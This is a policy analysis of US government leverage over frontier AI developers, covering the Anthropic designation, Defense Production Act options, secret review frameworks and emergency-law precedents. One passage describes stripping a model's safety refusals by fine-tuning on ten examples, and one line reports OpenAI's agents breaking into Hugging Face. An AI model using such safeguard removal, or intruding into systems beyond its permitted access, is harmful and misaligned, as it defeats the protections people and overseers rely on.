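Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argues that the panel turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive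 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

Until then, other federal agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it for their ordinary business but not in their work for the Pentagon. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat that order as fully in force.

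### Forcing supply and punishing refusal

Hegseth's two threats were hard to justify together. He could use the Defense Production Act only if the Pentagon needed Claude for national defence, whereas the designation meant Claude was too dangerous to keep. Lin treated the contradiction as evidence that nobody at the Pentagon believed Anthropic was a saboteur. She also noted that in April, weeks after declaring the company a threat, the government began discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

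The government's best answer is that a supplier can be both valuable and unreliable. A military that depends on a model has more to lose if the model refuses an order, and may need time to find a replacement. This would explain the six-month phase-out, but not why the Pentagon might force a supplier it distrusts to provide the same model indefinitely.

The two threats complemented each other, because Anthropic would be worse off for refusing whether or not the Pentagon could do without Claude. If the Pentagon needed Claude, it might compel Anthropic to supply it; otherwise, it might shut the company out.

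Most of the pressure on Anthropic came from the threat to its business outside the Pentagon contract. It stood to lose up to $200 million over two years from the contract itself, but billions if defence contractors had to stop doing business with it entirely. A government that can drive away all of a company's other customers is harder to refuse than one that is only a large customer. Lin blocked the wider ban, so the surviving designation is a much weaker threat to a developer with few military sales.

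It did not make Anthropic change its terms, but other companies have watched the case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. The Washington ruling applies that principle to training as well as contracts. A developer that wants military work now has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models, although nobody has ordered it to.

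### Serve us first, drop your terms, retrain your model

Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided how far Title I applies to a dispute like this. Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that it depends on exactly what the government demands.

The simplest demand would be that Anthropic serve the Pentagon first. If the company were short of computing power, a rated order could require it to run military requests before commercial ones. Title I is meant for such orders and covers services as well as goods, and Anthropic already sells the service in question. The company could dispute little except whether it had the capacity. But such an order would have been useless in February, because Anthropic was willing to serve the Pentagon and objected only to two uses.

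Hegseth was probably demanding the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government would argue that it was not asking Anthropic to make anything new. The restrictions exist only in the contract, and the California evidence supports this, since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on military systems. Title I allows the president to require a company to accept a contract, and that power would mean little if the company could write the contract to exclude what the military needed.

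Anthropic could cite the Commerce Department's own rules, which let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment. The two restrictions had applied to every military use of Claude from the start, so Anthropic could argue that they were regular terms. The rules also forbid a supplier to give rated orders worse terms than comparable civilian ones, but Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than its ordinary customers.

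The government might respond that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, not a supplier's views on how to fight a war. It could also point out that Anthropic had negotiated away most of its other restrictions. Rozenshtein considers the question contested. Neither side could easily win on the text alone, and courts often defer to a president on national defence.

The most extreme demand would be for Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks. The government could argue that defence suppliers routinely build to the customer's specification, and that Anthropic already makes a special version of Claude for military users. It could also cite March 2020, when Trump responded to the pandemic by directing officials to make General Motors accept a contract for ventilators, which the carmaker had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to build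 them with a specialist manufacturer, so nobody tested whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to make an unfamiliar product against its will.

Anthropic would have a stronger case against an order to retrain Claude than against one over contract terms. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, and Anthropic has never sold a Claude trained for autonomous killing. It could also argue that an order to change what a model will say is compelled speech. Rozenshtein objects more broadly that Congress has never set rules for military AI, and that a statute designed for steel mills and tank factories is a poor substitute.

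### Starving or feeding a project through its chips

The US government could put pressure on an AI developer through its cloud provider. Under the allocation power in Title I of the Defense Production Act, officials can order a cloud company to reserve capacity for defence work, to take or stop a particular action, or to limit how much of a resource goes to a given use. The government used this power in April 2020 to keep masks, gloves and respirators from leaving the country, but has not publicly used it on computing power.

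Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for a 29-day training run, and officials order the cloud company to set aside 60,000 of them for the military. If training slows in proportion, the run will take 72.5 days. The developer cannot claim damages from the cloud company, because Title VII of the Defense Production Act protects companies that obey such orders. It could sue the government, but a rival might release a better model before the case ended.

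Allocation can also help a favoured project. A company with a rated order must pass the priority on to suppliers of anything it needs to fill that order. A developer with an urgent military contract could therefore get chips or electrical equipment ahead of competitors that had ordered them earlier. The competitors would keep their owners, staff and freedom to train whatever they liked, but would have to wait for the hardware.

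Allocation is a crude way to control a project because officials can take away chips, but the developer decides which work to cut. It might cancel safety tests before it delays its next model. The order would also need a real defence purpose. If the 60,000 chips sat idle after officials took them, a judge would have good reason to suspect that officials only wanted to slow the developer down.

### Researchers who refuse

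An order under Title I of the Defense Production Act binds a company, but it does not stop the company's researchers from resigning. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and a researcher who leaves for a rival or a university does not violate the rules on rated orders. If enough of them left, the company could truthfully tell a court that it was unable to do the work.

Staff at AI companies have put pressure on their employers before by protesting, resigning or threatening to resign. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief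 in Washington in support of Anthropic, although signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job.

A researcher can also stay and do the work badly. An official who cannot judge a training run will struggle to tell deliberate delay from a failed experiment.

The staff a government would need depends on the task. Removing a model's refusals takes very little labour. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues largely undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Current models may be more resistant, but a handful of willing engineers with access to the weights could probably remove their refusals too. Making a model reliable enough to select targets is a research problem that requires people who understand the model well. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability, so an order that only removed Claude's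 refusals would leave the Pentagon with a model that still made the mistakes he was worried about.

If AI did more of the research, staff would be less able to block a government project by refusing to work on it. A retraining project that needs 40 researchers would need only ten if AI agents took over three-quarters of the work, and a government could find ten willing people at another developer or a defence contractor much more easily than 40. Each remaining researcher would have more power to obstruct the project, because they would control the agents' permissions and know where the work was likely to go wrong, but they would also be easier to replace or to persuade with money.

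The agents might also refuse if their developer had trained them to, but that safeguard would be fragile. Officials could use a rival's agents instead, and under the Washington ruling, a developer that trains its models to refuse military work risks being excluded from Pentagon contracts.

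## Voluntary agreements backed by the threat of orders

An order to an AI developer can lead to litigation, and an order to do work can lead researchers to resign. A request avoids both problems if the company agrees to it. Since June 2026 the US government has dealt with frontier developers largely through requests. It describes them as voluntary but has kept powers it could use to punish a refusal.

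### What makes a request hard to refuse

A developer has to weigh what it would lose by agreeing against what it might lose by refusing. Suppose a limited launch would cost it $50 million in sales, and an export order like the one against Fable 5 would cost it $1 billion. It should agree if it sees more than a one-in-20 chance that refusing would bring such an order. Officials need not mention that possibility, because the industry remembers the Fable 5 order.

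The company's chances in court also matter. If it expected a judge to suspend the order after a quarter of the damage was done, its loss would fall to $250 million, and it should refuse unless it thought the chance of an order was above one in five. The government therefore has a reason not to test a doubtful power in court, and if the company agrees to a request, there is no order for a judge to rule on.

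Developers also have to consider government powers other than export law. A developer may want defence contracts, which the supply-chain designation showed it can lose, or licences to ship chips abroad. It could also be investigated. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, the White House body that deals with developers. The task force's stated targets are foreign states, criminals and companies that break the law, and no public evidence shows that prosecutors have used it to press a developer. Still, an executive considering a White House request would know that the officials behind it are in contact with prosecutors.

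### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to create a test for AI models and a procedure for reviewing them (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The test is a classified benchmark of a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model passes the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cyber defence agency. Companies cannot run the classified test themselves, so they have to approach the government to learn whether a model is covered. Under President Biden's reporting rule, a company could work out whether it had to report by counting its own training operations.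 Because the benchmark measures hacking ability, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered.

Under the procedure, a developer can ask officials whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of these models could attract attackers.

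Choosing the partners gives the government a say in who gets access to a model, one of the six decisions that matter most. But the order has no procedure for handling disagreements. If officials found something alarming on day 29, section 3 would give them no power to stop the release.

Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An essay in Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement through the order alone. He would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not cite, or a new one from Congress.

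The disclaimer limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the export powers that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used against Anthropic ten days later. It also denies companies any right to enforce the order in court, so Anthropic could hardly have sued Lutnick for breaking it.

Before Trump signed the order, ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* relayed reports that the government might want access to models 90 days before their public release, along with access to the developers' infrastructure. The signed order drops the request for infrastructure and cuts the period to 30 days, but counts those days back from the release to trusted partners instead of the public release. If trusted partners then had the model to themselves for another 30 days, officials would first see it 60 days before the public did,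 a third less than the reported 90 days.

Companies also seem to have kept a harsher measure out of the order, which suggests they have some bargaining power. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which cites The Information, officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models until the industry objected.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Officials made their best-documented request before the framework existed. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and would release the models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created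 a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", Mayer Brown reports.

It is less clear who chose the partners. OpenAI said that their participation had been "shared with the government", which may just mean that it sent officials a list. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says that the federal government vetted the partners and that OpenAI acted under pressure.

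On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Officials had therefore changed which customers received a major release, and delayed general access by at least 12 days, without issuing an order. Altman's message shows that OpenAI would have preferred the open launch, but it doesn't show what the company thought would happen if it refused. OpenAI may have agreed because Anthropic's models had just gone offline. It may also have wanted to help design a process that would apply to all its later models.

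### A framework that companies could not copy

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but declined to say what it contained. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The executive order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official said the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified.

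The public knows about the framework mainly from people who attended briefings on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it defines a covered model as a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Neither of the last two terms is clearly defined. The test also differs from the one in the order, which concerns only cyber capabilities. The classified benchmark may supply the missing detail, but a company that has not seen it cannot know whether it does.

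During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. The framework would also limit employees' access, but Axios does not specify whose employees. Limits on government staff would protect the company's secrets, whereas limits on the company's own staff would give officials some control over a model's internal use, which the order never mentions.

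Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. This makes sense for testing, since early versions may behave differently from the product. But by then the company has finished training and probably set a launch date. Officials can still influence the safeguards and the choice of first customers, but not what the model learned to do.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, so it leaves out the releases that are hardest to reverse. Officials may have accepted this because they had little influence over the main foreign developers. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

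Even the companies at the briefings had to rely on memory, because the White House did not let them scan or photograph the document. A source quoted in Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The final copy also had no process for publicly reporting incidents, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

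Fortune (2026) reports that smaller developers fear the framework will favour closed models that customers come to regard as "government-approved". According to Semafor, companies outside the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. Both problems can arise even if officials don't deliberately favour anyone, because a company that helped edit the draft has a better idea of what officials will ask for.

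The government has a good reason to classify the test questions in its cyber benchmark. If it published them, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and hackers could learn which abilities worry officials most. But this does not explain why the White House also withholds the deadlines, the list of reviewing offices and the rules for choosing trusted partners.

### Why Conner calls it licensing

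Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system. In his view, the export order showed companies what could happen to them, OpenAI's limited launch showed that they understood, and the secret framework made the practice permanent.

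Critics on the right have reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement, describes the order as "de facto involuntary licensing". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, used almost the same phrase to Semafor.

Conner is right that a system can work like licensing without a licence. If every developer waits for a green light because it fears what would happen otherwise, the disclaimer in section 3 makes little practical difference. But his two main examples, the order against Anthropic and the GPT-5.6 request, came before the framework was complete, when officials had no agreed procedure. The framework may have made such interventions more orderly, or rarer. The phrase "green light" came from Axios, and it does not prove that OpenAI needed permission.

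The comparison with licensing makes informal requests look fairer than they are, because a developer that agrees to one has none of the protections of a licence applicant. A drug company applying for a licence knows the standard it has to meet, receives a formal decision and can challenge a refusal in court. Conner points out that under informal arrangements, officials could secretly accept one political party's national committee as a trusted partner and exclude the other's. His example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that anything like it has happened, but the public would have no way of finding out.

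He thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. He objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of a law. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the White House had still not released the framework.

### Auditors, boards and the White House accord

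On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed a different kind of agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general.

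Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said a company should first review its own risks, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Outside auditors and evaluators should then check its work, and its board should independently review their reports. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* adds that the companies promised an independent committee to oversee the internal teams that carry out the controls.

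According to this account, the audit reports go to the board, with no mention of the government. Officials get no veto and no right to see a model. The accord could make directors better informed, which would help if they wanted to restrain their managers. It gives the state much less than the executive order does, and less than even the embedded evaluators at Anthropic do, some of whom can publish what they find.

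Trump has called the accord "morally binding". It had no public timetable until 3 December, when officials met the six companies to set some dates. According to the White House's account of the meeting, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for checking that its models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways by 31 December. Each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

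These dates show whether a company has kept its word, at least on the points it has to announce. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge, because each company hires its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has been considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. Until then, missing a date may be more serious than the word "voluntary" suggests, because the company would be breaking a promise to a president who controls its contracts and export licences.

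### The Super Intelligence Force and Michael's warning

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

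At the same meeting the Force agreed to commission the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) relays a White House account that nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules. That week, however, before anyone had published a reporting deadline, the Force's leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated".

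The Force has begun to fill that gap. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, is building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (where users get past a model's safeguards) to the government. Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

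American stockbrokers already have a body of this kind, FINRA. But federal law requires most of them to join it, and FINRA can bar a broker from the industry. Without such a law, an AI body could only expel a member, and the member would go on selling its models. The body would have to rely on the government's other powers to punish anyone.

In an interview published on 19 October, Michael vowed to use a range of executive tools against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. When asked, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that people could "count on this administration, this president to act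 with urgency".

His example was Anthropic, which he said refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, a White House official had earlier told Politico that the controls came after "begging them for hours", while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had ever refused to fix anything. The disputed details probably matter less to other developers than the fact that a senior official now cites the case as a warning.

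Michael had sounded quite different a month earlier, on 16 September, when he opposed government stakes in AI companies and said "We don't want government to get in the middle", according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He distinguished between regulating products in advance, which he associated with Europe, and holding companies responsible when a product fails. The order against Fable 5 fits that distinction because the model was already on sale, but the GPT-5.6 request conflicts with it because officials intervened before the launch.

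### Telling cooperation from control

The administration can make a reasonable case that this is flexible cooperation. Companies commented on the framework and won at least one important argument about the order. A voluntary process can also change faster than a statute, which is useful when a new model may have abilities nobody planned for. Developers also have their own reasons to want a review, since government testers with classified knowledge may find flaws that a company missed, and a company whose model later causes harm can say that it let officials review it.

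However, officials changed OpenAI's launch two weeks after they had forced Anthropic's models offline. Michael, one of the officials responsible for relations with the companies, has since publicly linked cooperation to export controls. It is hard to call a request purely voluntary when he has named the penalty for refusing. The evidence favours the view that officials controlled the release of frontier models in June and July 2026 without published rules.

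The accord looks much more like cooperation, since it leaves every decision with the companies. The framework is harder to place, because the public cannot see how officials have used it since August. Counting how often companies agree to requests would not settle the matter, as they would agree to sensible requests under either reading. Other evidence would be more useful:

| Evidence | What cooperation would look like | What control would look like |
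|---|---|---|
| A developer refuses a request and launches anyway | Officials state their disagreement and leave it there | An export order, investigation or lost contract follows |
| A launch date moves after a review | Testers found a flaw, and the launch goes ahead once the company fixes it | The company never learns what the problem was |
| Two companies' models get similar test results | Officials make similar requests | The company that has criticised the administration gets harsher ones |
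| Officials and executives exchange messages | They discuss tests and safeguards | Officials bring up unrelated contracts or licences |

A refusal would be the most informative of these, but it is the least likely if the threat works. Launch records are a more realistic source of evidence. In September, a month after the White House completed the framework, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest cybersecurity risk threshold. If OpenAI published its original launch plan, the date it gave officials access and any changes they requested, outsiders could compare the case with GPT-5.6.

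Some evidence may come out without the companies' help. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that on 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices for the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. Those documents would reveal the rules but probably not what officials said to executives in private. A congressional committee with subpoena power could question OpenAI's executives under oath about those conversations and about what they thought would happen if they refused. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the companies' dealings with the administration.

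## How quickly new emergency law can be written

A government whose existing powers fall short can ask the legislature to pass emergency legislation, a new statute passed in days or weeks by shortening the normal procedure. In April 2025 the British Parliament took one day to pass the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which let a minister run a steelmaker while its Chinese shareholders kept their shares. The Act is the closest recent model for taking effective control of a private company by statute.

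### One Saturday in April 2025

British Steel operates the UK's last two working blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe in Lincolnshire. The Chinese group Jingye bought the company out of insolvency in 2020. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026), Jingye turned down £500 million of government support on 25 March 2025 and said it would consult staff on closing the furnaces. Three days later, officials told ministers that there was "no affordable solution" for keeping steelmaking at Scunthorpe. They had no budget or legal power to intervene.

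On 31 March officials learned that orders for raw materials were being cancelled or diverted. A blast furnace that runs out of materials cools down, and restarting it is costly and complicated. The two sides blamed each other for the failed talks. Jingye told the auditors that the government's offer was lower than it had expected and had onerous conditions. Jonathan Reynolds, then business secretary, told MPs that the government had also offered to buy the raw materials, but that Jingye had instead asked for hundreds of millions of pounds with nothing to stop it moving the money to China.

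The government announced on Friday 11 April that it would recall Parliament from its Easter break the next day. According to the official record of the debate, Hansard's *House of Commons* (2025), MPs met at 11 a.m., had until noon to propose amendments, and had to finish every stage by 2 p.m. The opposition complained that it had seen the bill only 90 minutes before the sitting. A Labour MP who supported it said he had had ten minutes to read it. The House of Lords began a general debate at noon, before the Commons had finished, and passed the bill that afternoon.

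The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* notes that Parliament passed the ministers' five-page text without amendment. Jingye later complained in a statement carried by AAP that the whole process took "just six hours".

### What the Act lets a minister do

Section 2 of the UK's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets a minister send a steelmaker in England a written notice if it appears to the minister that the company has stopped using certain assets, or might stop, and the minister considers their continued use to be in the public interest. The company, its directors and its managers must then follow the minister's directions. The minister can tell them to sign contracts, hire people, appoint officers, pay suppliers or hand over information, and can forbid them to start insolvency proceedings.

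Section 3 creates a step-in power, which lets officials run a private business themselves. The minister can use it if the company disobeys a direction or he thinks it might. He may then do anything the company could do to keep the assets in safe use, and his acts legally count as the company's own. Officials can enter the site by force and stop anyone selling or moving the assets. The government can recover its costs from the company or from others in the same group.

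Anyone who ignores a direction without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to two years. Anyone who is on the premises or has dealings with the company faces the same penalty for refusing to give officials reasonable help. A similar clause in an AI law would cover researchers and cloud companies as well as executives. Researchers could still resign, but those who stayed could not openly refuse to help.

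The compensation terms are much vaguer than the penalties. The minister "may" set up a scheme to compensate the company, and "may" pay anyone else who loses money by obeying him, but he has no duty to do either. Reynolds told MPs that the state would pay fair market value if it ever took ownership, but that the market value was effectively zero.

The Act has no expiry date. When Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, asked why, Reynolds replied that he did not want the powers "a minute longer than is necessary" but could not yet say how long that would be. Earlier emergency laws had time limits. The Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 expired at the end of 2016, and the Coronavirus Act 2020 limited most of its temporary powers to two years. Ministers could have set a similar limit in 2025 without delaying the Act.

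The Constitution Society also objects that the Act contains "disguised legislation". A minister can give directions that bind a company much as a statute does, without having to put them before Parliament.

An AI version would need to change the purpose of the law as well as its definition of the industry. Directions under the 2025 Act can only serve "the continued and safe use" of the assets. That would suit a government that wanted to keep a model running for hospitals after its developer withdrew it. A minister who wanted to stop a training run would need a different purpose, such as preventing serious harm, and MPs would probably argue for longer about what that covers.

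### Fifteen months of control without ownership

Officials and advisers from the accountancy firm EY were on site the day the Act passed. The government kept Jingye's representatives out of the premises and away from the company's accounts. British Steel appointed an interim chief executive two days later. The intervention came just in time, since on 25 April the works were one day from falling to their minimum stock of iron ore pellets.

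By the end of January 2026, the minister had issued 17 instructions, and both furnaces were still running. The government had spent £377 million, or about £1.3 million a day. Jingye had reported losses of £700,000 a day, although cash funding and reported losses are different measures. Production was behind target almost every week, partly because of old equipment. The National Audit Office found no budget or spending limit for the intervention, and the Treasury approved each payment separately. By July the cost had reached £555 million, according to Manx Radio's *British Steel taken into public ownership*.

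In May 2026 Peter Kyle, Reynolds's successor, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the arrangement was "increasingly unsustainable" because the Act restricted measures that could cut costs and improve performance. He also said that talks on a sale had failed and that the government would repeal the Act (letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State*, 2026). The government introduced a nationalisation bill the next day.

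That bill became law on 15 July, according to the UK Parliament's entry for the *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026), and the government took ownership almost at once. Westminster Brief's *British Steel* (2026) reports that a minister apologised to MPs because the transfer had taken effect before they saw the regulations. He said an independent valuer would decide on compensation, which "could be nil". Jingye wants full compensation and has begun consultations under an investment treaty, according to Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026).

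The government could decide nearly everything that happened at British Steel's furnaces, but after 15 months it still wanted the shares. This suggests that effective control does not always make ownership unnecessary. However, the government was paying the bills of a loss-making company that needed rebuilding. An AI developer with plenty of customers and investors could fund itself, so a government might be content to control a few decisions for years.

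The slower bill also gave Parliament time to consider amendments. MPs spent two days on it in committee and voted 287 to 157 against a £500 million limit on spending without their approval, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026). The Lords did change the bill, making ministers return to Parliament every two years to keep the main powers, as Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* explains.

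### How long other laws took

The table shows the number of calendar days from a bill's introduction to the day it became law, so a bill that became law the day it was introduced is listed as zero. The last column counts from an event that prompted the law.

| Law | Introduced | Became law | Days | Days from the earlier event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Emergency Banking Act | 9 March 1933 | 9 March 1933 | 0 | 3, from the closure of all banks |
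| UK Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act | 12 April 2025 | 12 April 2025 | 0 | 18, from Jingye's refusal of support |
| UK Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act | 14 July 2014 | 17 July 2014 | 3 | 100, from a ruling by the EU's highest court |
| US Patriot Act | 23 October 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 3 | 45, from the September 11 attacks |
| UK Coronavirus Act | 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 6 | 54, from the first confirmed British cases |
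| US law on TikTok | 5 March 2024 | 24 April 2024 | 50 | 1,357, from Trump's first order against the app |
| UK Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act | 14 May 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 62 | 459, from the takeover at Scunthorpe |

Some of these numbers depend on which version of a bill one counts from. The Patriot Act took three days from its final version, but 24 from the first House version. The TikTok law took 50 days from the first standalone bill, but seven from the revised text that Congress attached to a foreign aid package.

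A bigger problem is that the table includes only laws that passed. The RESTRICT Act of March 2023 would have let the Commerce Department ban foreign technology such as TikTok, but it never reached a vote. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill to create a federal office that would review frontier models before release. It lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. Even a severe crisis does not guarantee a majority. In September 2008, with banks failing, the House of Representatives voted down the government's rescue plan, and share prices fell sharply that afternoon. Congress passed a revised plan four days later.

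So the table is a fair guide to how fast a legislature can act once it has decided to, but not to how likely a government's bill is to pass.

### Why some bills move fast

The laws that passed quickly responded to crises that legislators could see. In 1933 the banks were shut, and in 2025 MPs could understand that the furnaces would soon go cold. A dangerous training run looks like any other from outside. Legislators would have to rely on officials or the company to tell them something was wrong, and experts might well disagree in public. A cyberattack by a model would be much easier to act on, but the law would come after the harm.

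Ministers or officials had usually prepared some of the text too. Treasury staff held over from the Hoover administration drafted much of the 1933 banking bill, and the Coronavirus Act built on a bill that civil servants had prepared for an influenza pandemic. Reynolds said the steel bill broadly copied powers already in the Civil Contingencies Act.

A narrow target helps a bill move quickly, but the target can be too narrow. Reynolds explained that a bill aimed only at British Steel would have been a hybrid bill, which follows a much slower procedure because it singles out particular private interests. He therefore wrote the bill to cover all steelmakers in England and left the difficult questions about ownership for later. An AI bill could use a general test, such as the computing power behind a model, even if only one or two companies met it.

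The government also needs the votes, and Westminster and Washington differ most in how easily it can get them. A British government normally has a Commons majority and controls the timetable. The Lords can delay most bills but seldom obstruct one the Commons has passed in an emergency, and the monarch's assent is a formality.

In the United States, the president cannot set the timetable of either chamber of Congress, and a single senator can delay an emergency AI bill for nearly a week even if the other 99 support it. Suppose the majority leader files a motion on Monday to end debate on whether to take up the bill. The Senate votes on that motion on Wednesday, and the opponent can then prolong debate by up to 30 hours. The leader has to repeat the procedure for the bill itself, so the final vote comes on about Sunday.

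The House would have to pass the same text, and the president would have to sign it. If the president's party did not control both chambers, the bill would also need support from the other party. The two parties may agree in a real emergency, as they did in 2001, but each would have reason to distrust a bill that gave the other control over AI companies.

### Powers that need no new statute

Some governments have already put emergency powers into law. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act lets the home affairs minister intervene in essential services, including some data centres. If a serious incident threatens the country's stability, defence or security, and no other law offers an effective response, the minister can authorise officials to demand information or order the operator to act. Disobeying such an order is an offence that carries up to two years in prison.

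For cyber incidents the minister can go further and ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to enter the operator's systems. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree, and the operator must be unwilling or unable to deal with the incident. Each authorisation lasts at most 20 days. These conditions are much tighter than those in the British steel law, probably because the Australian parliament wrote them before it knew which company they would apply to.

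Germany took control of two Russian-owned energy companies in 2022 by making its network regulator their trustee. On 4 April the economy ministry used foreign trade law to give the regulator the shareholders' voting rights in Gazprom Germania, a gas company whose Russian parent had tried to transfer it without approval. The regulator could then replace the managers and give them instructions. In September the ministry did much the same to Rosneft Deutschland, which owned about 12 per cent of the country's oil refining capacity. This time it used an energy security law that the German parliament had strengthened in May. (The Dutch government used a law from 1952 for its order on the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025.)

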